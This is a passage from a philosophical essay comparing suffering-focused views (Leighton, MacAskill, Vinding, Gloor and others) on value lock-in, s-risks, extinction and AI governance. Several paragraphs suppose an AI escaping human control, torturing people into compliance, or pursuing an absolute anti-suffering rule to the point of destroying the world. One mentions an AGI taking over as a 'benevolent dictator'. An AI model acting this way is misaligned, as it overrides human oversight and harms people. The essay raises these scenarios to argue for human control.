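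Leighton's principles leave room for such errors. Everyone could agree that all beings that suffer deserve concern and still disagree about whether insects or computer programs suffer. If an early lock-in wrongly excluded some beings, they would have no remedy. Leighton's reliance on intuition is a more serious problem here. He can revise an intuitive judgement when it would lead to a terrible outcome, but an AI system with a fixed rule might not do the same. If its designers made preventing extreme suffering an absolute priority and described the limits badly, it could destroy the world to end suffering, as Smart's world-exploder would.

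Some people who share his concern for suffering are cautious for a related reason. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* counts advocacy of moral norms among the broad approaches, which could improve many possible futures but could also backfire by changing many things at once. The guide identifies an advantage in narrower work, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict.

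MacAskill can't avoid entrenchment completely either. In *Better Futures* he aims for a state he calls viatopia, in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without first knowing what that would be. Existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. To keep such a society open, somebody has to stop would-be autocrats from taking it over. Leighton can reasonably ask why protection from torture shouldn't have the same status as protection from autocracy.

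As a safeguard, MacAskill prefers temporary commitments, under which new laws and institutions would lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renewed them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years, and Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under interim agreements that helped persuade other countries to join. Expiry dates suit questions that nobody yet understands, such as how to divide resources in space, but putting one on a ban on torture would give each generation's rulers a chance to let the ban lapse. A compromise would make the ban hard to repeal but require regular reviews of which beings it covers and how to apply it. That would preserve most of what Leighton wants and allow later generations to correct some of his mistakes.

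### Changing values by relieving suffering now

Leighton believes that relieving suffering today can influence a future lock-in by making compassion normal. He argues that we already have the technical means to address most direct causes of suffering. Doctors could give better pain relief, governments could meet more people's needs, and societies could stop abusing animals. The main exception is the suffering of wild animals, which he thinks people should approach carefully.

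Leighton also gives a reason to do with AI. An AGI designed to share human values may learn them from what people do, so our treatment of those in agony could affect how the AGI treats them. If society seems to care only about the future, the AGI might learn that present suffering is a low priority. Leighton doesn't claim that this is the most likely outcome. MacAskill expects AI companies to want models that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy. If so, the companies' choices may matter more than society's general conduct. They could train a model to condemn cruelty in a society that practises it, or to accept whatever most customers accept.

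A commenter on *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through artificial intelligence alignment* raised a broader objection, aimed at moral circle expansion (the effort to make people care about more kinds of beings) rather than at Leighton. The commenter argued that such campaigns would make the crucial difference in relatively few of the ways an AI dystopia could arise. Humans would have to keep enough control over the AI for their values to matter, and the campaign would have to change the minds of people shaping the AI who would not have become compassionate anyway. This weakens Leighton's case for shaping AI through values, but his work on pain relief would be worthwhile even if no AI system ever learned from it.

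### From pain relief to governing AI

After 2022 OPIS turned these ideas into proposals about government. It was preparing a guide in late 2023, according to *World Governance Approaches to Suffering*, and published it in June 2025 as *Compassionate Governance*. The guide combines ethics with work on conflict resolution, complex systems and game theory. Among other problems, it addresses traps such as arms races, in which each party has reason to compete even though all would be better off cooperating. Leighton had drawn on the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger for the underlying dilemma, which is that catastrophes are more likely when power is scattered, because nobody can stop the race, but concentrated power can easily become tyranny.

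OPIS recommends citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study an issue and propose policies, and voting systems that represent people better than first-past-the-post. It also lists policies to prevent suffering in humans, animals and possibly machines. On AI, the guide argues for trying to keep humans in control. Leighton had written in 2022 that if humans lost control, an AGI that took over would need to be like the most compassionate benevolent dictator, eradicating extreme suffering without threatening people or unduly limiting their freedom.

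Democratic reform partly answers the worry about entrenching values, because institutions that people can amend are safer than an uncorrectable machine. But a citizens' assembly might hear all the evidence and still vote to keep factory farms. Leighton would then have to choose between the process he recommends and the outcome he considers most urgent. He also knows that it is hard to persuade people of these ideas. In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, Leighton (2026) asks how anyone can bring up compassion in a security briefing "without getting laughed out of the building".

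In July 2026 Leighton and Veldran applied the argument to AI in more detail, sorting the dangers into three categories. First, people might misuse AI, for example to run a repressive surveillance state or to make factory farms more efficient. Second, an AI with harmful goals might escape control and exploit people, or torture them to force compliance. Third, an AI might escape control while pursuing the values its society gave it, which could mean expanding factory farming or creating digital beings that suffer as a by-product of other work. The list also includes milder harms, such as unemployment and monitoring at work, so it is broader than Leighton's usual concern with extreme suffering.

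The category of flawed values matters most to Leighton and Veldran's argument. Engineers usually call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals people intended. In a society that wants cheap meat, a system could meet this test while multiplying the number of animals in cages. Leighton and Veldran therefore write that aligning powerful AI with society's present values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment" and could make today's moral blind spots permanent.

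This sounds close to MacAskill's warning about locking in any era's values. It also seems to conflict with Leighton's earlier confidence that we already know the core principles. He can hold both views if the principles people endorse are better than the ones they act on. Many people who say cruelty to animals is wrong still buy meat from factory farms. An AI trained on their purchases would learn different values from one trained on their considered judgements.

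Leighton and Veldran say that AI governance has largely overlooked these dangers. The neglect is easier to see in official policy than in the literature on AI and ethics, where several works address them. *Better Futures* calls for more work on what AI should be aligned with. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* argues that most alignment research aims to get AI to carry out users' tasks, which would leave the suffering of wild animals and the well-being of digital minds unresolved. *AI Moral Alignment* argues that the human values meant to guide AI have themselves caused many of the risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering has also called for more attention to the subject in *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*.

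Leighton and Veldran make four recommendations to policymakers and developers:

- make suffering prevention a priority in developing and governing AI;
- assess how AI systems affect suffering;
- keep the systems under responsible human control;
- cooperate internationally on the basis of compassionate values.

The call for assessment is the easiest to act on. A regulator could ask the maker of a farm-management system how it would change the animals' lives, much as regulators already ask builders about environmental effects. The call for human control is more complicated, because such control protects against an AI that pursues its own goals but not against a dictator who fully controls an AI and uses it for torture. The recommendation therefore depends on the control being "responsible", which in turn depends on the change in values that Leighton has wanted all along.

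### How close MacAskill now comes

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that longtermists should give more attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. He distinguishes Surviving, avoiding a near-total loss of value this century through extinction or permanent disempowerment, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive. He puts the chance of survival above 80% and expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

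If the chance of survival is exactly 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best possible one, removing every threat to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of such a future. The expected gain is 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise its value from 10% to 100%, and with an 80% chance of survival the expected gain is 72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill doesn't conclude that work on flourishing is 36 times as important, because progress on flourishing may be much harder. He considers the two tasks roughly comparable in priority.

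This concedes much of Leighton's complaint about the focus on survival. MacAskill also shares Leighton's sense of urgency, since he thinks AI could soon allow some people to shape the future permanently. He proposes gaining time by preventing autocracy, delaying decisions about space and slowing AI development. He recommends deliberative democracy and better voting methods, as OPIS does, and supports protections for AI systems that may be able to suffer. The two could probably work together on near-term policies.

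They still disagree about what makes a future a failure. MacAskill says that a future could be wonderful compared with today's world and still fall far short of what is possible. Suppose humanity lived on Earth for a million years, in peace and without extreme suffering, but never settled other planets. MacAskill could think that nearly all of the future's potential value had been lost, while Leighton would consider his first priority met and see no urgent reason to create more people elsewhere.

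The disagreement also affects what each would fund. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, so he still accepts that enough happiness can offset suffering, which Leighton rejects. MacAskill takes s-risks seriously but suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better is generally a higher priority. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create terrible ones, and he notes that many people working on s-risks have struggled to tell which actions would reduce them. That difficulty affects Leighton's plans as well. But given equally reliable ways to prevent extreme suffering and to make a good future far happier, Leighton would choose to prevent the suffering, while MacAskill would first want to know how much happiness was at stake.

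## How his view compares with Vinding and the Center for Reducing Suffering

Leighton's dispute with MacAskill keeps returning to offsetting, which MacAskill accepts and Leighton rejects. Magnus Vinding also rejects it, so comparing him with Leighton shows what is distinctive in the rest of Leighton's view. Vinding works to reduce extreme suffering for all sentient beings and co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Tobias Baumann, who has written a book on s-risks. Vinding's books include *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), *Reasoned Politics* and *Compassionate Purpose* (May 2026).

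The Lifeboat Foundation lists Vinding among those who endorsed Leighton's *The Tango of Ethics*. Leighton, in turn, called Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* "a welcome antidote to the bold claims and strong opinions" of politics and activism, and praised its use of findings from sociology and psychology.

### The same priority on different foundations

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding discusses how to give extreme suffering lexical priority in practice, so that preventing it comes before any amount of lesser goods. He also replies to critics of suffering-focused views and criticises MacAskill's case for creating happy people. Leighton would agree with most of this.

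Leighton and Vinding differ about why preventing extreme suffering should take priority. One chapter of Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* sets out a moral realist case. It argues, roughly, that a person in agony learns from the experience itself that it is bad and should stop, and that this is a fact whatever anyone else thinks. Leighton rejects moral realism, and in *The Tango of Ethics* he avoids the traditional language of morality. He therefore can't tell someone who feels no compassion that they have overlooked a fact, as a realist can.

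The difference matters less in practice, because Vinding doesn't rely on realism alone. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (2025), he recommends several complementary foundations instead of a single one that may be brittle. Someone who doubts that moral facts exist can still accept most of his advice.

### Small disasters and astronomical ones

The Center mainly does research, much of it on s-risks. Leighton wants to prevent all extreme suffering, including cases that affect only a few people, and he works through campaigns and proposals for government. For example, OPIS launched its guide to compassionate governance with panellists from the food organisation ProVeg, Combatants for Peace, and PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause AI development (OPIS, *New publication compassionate governance launch webinar*, 2025).

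Lukas Gloor, who has written about priorities for people with suffering-focused views, gives the main reason to concentrate on s-risks. He imagines that 10% of possible futures continue much like today and another 10% contain astronomical suffering. If we also assume that each terrible future contains a million times as much suffering as one like today's, and count the suffering in a future like today's as one unit, we can compare two improvements. Turning every future like today's into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units of expected suffering (10% × 1). Lowering the chance of the terrible futures from 10% to 9% would prevent 10,000 units (1% × 1,000,000), which is 100,000 times as much.

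Leighton's point that every victim needs relief equally urgently is a good reason not to forget small disasters, but it doesn't help a donor choose between small and astronomical ones when the money can't cover both. The calculation also has a weakness, because it depends on people being able to tell which actions make the terrible futures less likely. Knutsson, who is also affiliated with the Center, supports a strong focus on s-risks but thinks people should still devote significant resources to current suffering.

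Leighton and Vinding also both want better politics. OPIS proposes changing how citizens make decisions, through assemblies and fairer voting. Vinding puts more weight on finding reliable proxies for future suffering, meaning conditions that make it more likely and that people can act on today, such as a rise in sadism among the powerful. The two approaches complement each other, because a citizens' assembly would need some idea of which conditions to watch.

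Vinding's 2025 essays on long-term uncertainty neither support nor oppose Leighton's wish to entrench compassionate values early. The Center's writers warn against a lock-in of harmful values, which Leighton also fears. Vinding has also argued that moral circle expansion might increase future suffering. For example, people who come to value animals or digital minds could decide to create many more of them. Leighton's principles partly guard against this because he asks people to respond to urgent need rather than to value more lives.

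Gloor comes closer to contradicting Leighton, because he also worries that an early lock-in could leave out beings people would later care about, such as insect-like digital minds.

### Would preventing extinction increase suffering?

Extinction would make space colonisation from Earth, and the astronomical suffering it might cause, much less likely. Gloor thinks the opposite danger, that humanity dies out and so fails to relieve vast suffering elsewhere, is less likely because the universe looks empty. He therefore finds most work to prevent extinction unpromising and possibly harmful from a purely suffering-focused standpoint.

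But Gloor estimates that there is about an 80 to 93% chance that a large biological or nuclear disaster would only delay space colonisation, because survivors would rebuild. Preventing such a disaster therefore has two opposite effects. It makes colonisation more likely, and it leaves the present civilisation, rather than a rebuilt one, to colonise space.

If the chance of recovery is 85%, preventing the disaster lowers the overall s-risk only if a rebuilt civilisation would be at least 18% more likely than ours to cause astronomical suffering, since 1/0.85 is about 1.18. With a 93% chance of recovery, the threshold is about 8%, and with an 80% chance it is 25%. Gloor expects a rebuilt civilisation to be somewhat worse than ours but tentatively doubts that the difference is large enough. Nobody can estimate this difference to within a few percentage points, so his conclusion could easily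 be wrong.

He treats AI separately, because an AI that killed humanity could still spread suffering through space. Aligning AI is therefore probably good even for someone who cares only about suffering. The main exception is a near miss, in which engineers get an AI's values almost right but the small error makes the outcome worse than if the AI were completely indifferent to human values.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to s-risks, is more cautious. He argues that reducing extinction risk is not robustly good, which leaves open whether it is bad. He was answering Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expected humanity's descendants to share our considered values and use their technology to promote welfare. DiGiovanni points out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong,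 because factory farming followed. Artificial minds are even stranger to us than animals, so people may make the same mistake with them.

Neither writer supports trying to cause extinction. DiGiovanni gives four reasons:

- violence would discredit the effort to reduce suffering;
- altruists should cooperate with people who have other values;
- attempts to cause extinction could bring about other catastrophes instead;
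- moral uncertainty and common sense both count against such extreme acts.

All four would still apply to someone convinced that an empty world is better. But the first and third are predictions about consequences, so they don't answer Smart's objection.

Gloor also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the plan failing. He thinks morality includes caring about suffering and, separately, respecting other people's life goals. Most people want humanity to go on, so respect for their goals wouldn't support extinction, even if concern for suffering did. This is very close to the "+" in xNU+, but Gloor bases it on fairness and reciprocity between people with different aims, whereas Leighton relies on the strength of the intuition. Gloor's basis is firmer, because we still have reason to honor a fair agreement after learning that evolution explains why the other side wanted it.

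Teo Ajantaival (2022) examines theories that lack that second part. They count only experienced problems and hold that nothing outweighs them. On these theories, no world can be better than an empty one, though a world in which every life is untroubled is equally good. If even one life contains a minor problem, the empty world is better, all else being equal. Leighton avoids this result with the "x" and the "+", as he did with Ord's pricked thumb.

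Ajantaival argues that theories which allow offsetting have worse implications. On such theories, it would be justified to replace a world of contented beings, who feel no pleasure but lack nothing, with a large enough paradise of intense bliss, even if that paradise ends in hell for everyone in it. He distinguishes these thought experiments from real decisions, for which he recommends treating non-violence as absolute, because societies that abandon it are more likely to end up causing astronomical suffering. He adds that humanity might be more peaceful than another civilisation that would otherwise use the same resources, so people who want less suffering shouldn't assume that human extinction would help.

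In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) looks for aims that people with different moral views can share. He compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some tickets lead to terrible futures, and reducing s-risks to improving the tickets humanity already holds. People who disagree about preventing extinction can still agree on reducing s-risks. Extinction, present suffering and s-risks also share many risk factors, including fanaticism, escalating conflicts and indifference to some kinds of beings. Leighton's programme of compassion and cooperation addresses most of these factors.

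Knutsson comes closest to Leighton's condition with his rule that measures against extinction should not raise the risk of large-scale severe suffering. He derives it from the ethics of risk rather than from a theory about maximising or minimising anything. Imposing a risk on someone is harder to justify if they haven't consented, somebody else benefits, and the benefit removes nothing bad. For example, it may be right to drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, but not to put pedestrians at the same risk to give somebody a more intense pleasure.

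Attempts to fill the future with happy lives have all of these features. A terrible future and a good one would contain different people, because their histories would be so different, so the people who suffered in the terrible one would never have had a chance to flourish in the good one. Leighton could use this argument to explain why a high expected total doesn't justify the gamble, without having to say exactly where suffering becomes unbearable.

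The two conditions still differ. Leighton's applies to the future that people preserve, which must reflect the prevention of extreme suffering. Knutsson's applies to each measure they take, so he doesn't require the whole future to be compassionate. But his condition is stricter in another way. Making survival more likely without changing anything else also makes a terrible future more likely, as in the earlier example of halving only the extinction risk. Read strictly, his condition excludes a measure that makes survival more likely unless it also makes the surviving futures safer. Knutsson therefore favours work such as preventing great wars, or helping victims of aggression in ways that also improve their ability to defend themselves.

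Knutsson also gives less weight than Leighton to the survival of humanity as such. He sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet and doubts that positive value exists. For him, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and the end of the species adds no separate loss. Leighton's "+" gives him a reason to regret even a painless extinction.

### Can anyone tell what will help?

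All these recommendations assume that people have some idea which actions reduce suffering in the long term. DiGiovanni questioned this in 2025, arguing that we may be clueless about the overall effects of anything we do. A child saved by a vaccine may grow up to eat meat or to campaign against factory farms, and the effects continue for millions of years. If nobody can tell whether the total effect is good or bad, there seems to be no reason to choose one cause over another. DiGiovanni's argument is about altruism in general, but it clearly applies to Leighton's plans to shape the far future.

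In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (2025), Vinding asks what would follow if we were completely clueless about the long-term consequences of our actions, though he is not convinced that we are. Suppose a person gives 95% of their confidence to the view that all consequences count equally, and 5% to a view that counts only consequences people can realistically assess. If we are clueless, the first view provides no guidance, so it does not contradict the guidance that the second still provides. The person should therefore follow the second view, and the same reasoning applies if they give it only 1%.

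Vinding illustrates how far such a limited view might reach. In one model, where population grows steadily and the weight of future events declines exponentially, about 99% of the value we can influence falls within the next 700 years. In another, with faster growth from space settlement and a different rate of decline, almost all of it falls within 10,000 years. He defends the limit with the principle that people can only have duties they are able to carry out. He also thinks nearly everyone would help a person in agony in front of them without first working out the effects on the distant future.

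A commenter on the essay pointed out a gap in this argument: there are many ways to limit which consequences count, and they can lead to opposite choices. The commenter's example is a donation to the Humane Slaughter Association, which might help farmed animals soon but increase wild animal suffering later by raising the price of meat from larger animals. To use invented numbers, the donation might prevent 100 units of suffering in the first 10 years and cause 300 in the next 50. It would then reduce suffering over 10 years but increase it over 60. Without a good reason to prefer one horizon, the donor is again clueless about whether to give.

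This objection limits Vinding's reply but doesn't defeat it. His argument still works when an action's effects are consistently good or consistently bad over every time horizon people can assess, as may be the case with pain relief for a dying patient. It works less well for large reforms, whose effects may switch between good and bad several times.

His second reply relies on virtue. He imagines a general who could stop their soldiers from torturing people but has no idea what the long-term consequences would be. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. Vinding argues that virtue can also favour effectiveness, since it seems more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10. This is a sensible fallback, but it can't settle every choice of strategy, because two compassionate people could still disagree about whether to spend the next decade on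 morphine or on voting reform.

Leighton's published case for entrenching values early doesn't answer DiGiovanni's argument. He considers an early start low-risk, which someone who believes in cluelessness would deny. He could borrow a point that Ajantaival takes from Vinding, that we can have some idea which strategies are good without knowing how things will turn out. A chess player can't foresee the end of a game but still knows not to give away the queen. But chess players have learned from many finished games, and nobody has yet seen how a value lock-in turns out.

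The objection applies less to OPIS's original work. Knutsson argues that relieving a person's suffering creates relatively little risk for others when that person would exist anyway, and gives chronic joint pain in an older person as an example. He cites OPIS's work on this point. So Leighton has better evidence that pain relief will reduce suffering than that governance reform will, even though he expects governance reform to do more good.

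### Two programmes for governing AI

The Center's proposals on AI are close to Leighton's. In 2026 it proposed a field it calls suffering-focused AI governance, which would study how the institutions, policies and norms that shape AI could reduce suffering as effectively as possible. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* lists many of the dangers that Leighton and Veldran describe, including misuse, concentrated power and the suffering of artificial minds. Both works also say that such concerns are neglected, and a study by Alistair Stewart and Ronen Bar supports them on one point. Stewart reports in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance* that intergovernmental frameworks for AI systematically leave out the interests of animals, and that the few that mention animals usually treat them as resources or as parts of an ecosystem.

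The main difference is how much each side thinks it knows. Leighton and Veldran already have recommendations for policymakers, whereas the Center mostly offers questions and a method for choosing among them. It would rank problems by how important, neglected and solvable they are, then check existing proposals for their effects on suffering. For example, a researcher using this method might ask whether a licensing rule meant to stop bioweapons would also cover an AI system that runs factory farms.

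The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* explains some of this caution. It presents the case that AI could lock in harmful values, then questions whether a small group of altruists can influence a technology driven by strong economic and strategic pressures. Even technical alignment could backfire by making AI more useful to people who want to misuse it. The essay recommends building the field and funding neglected research, such as work on artificial suffering, while staying ready to act more directly if necessary. Leighton, who fears an early lock-in, is less willing to wait.

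His recommendations nevertheless depend on the kind of research the Center wants. Scientists have studied hens for decades, so a regulator could already assess whether an AI system that manages a farm makes them suffer. To assess suffering in the AI system itself, the regulator would first need a way to tell whether the system can suffer.
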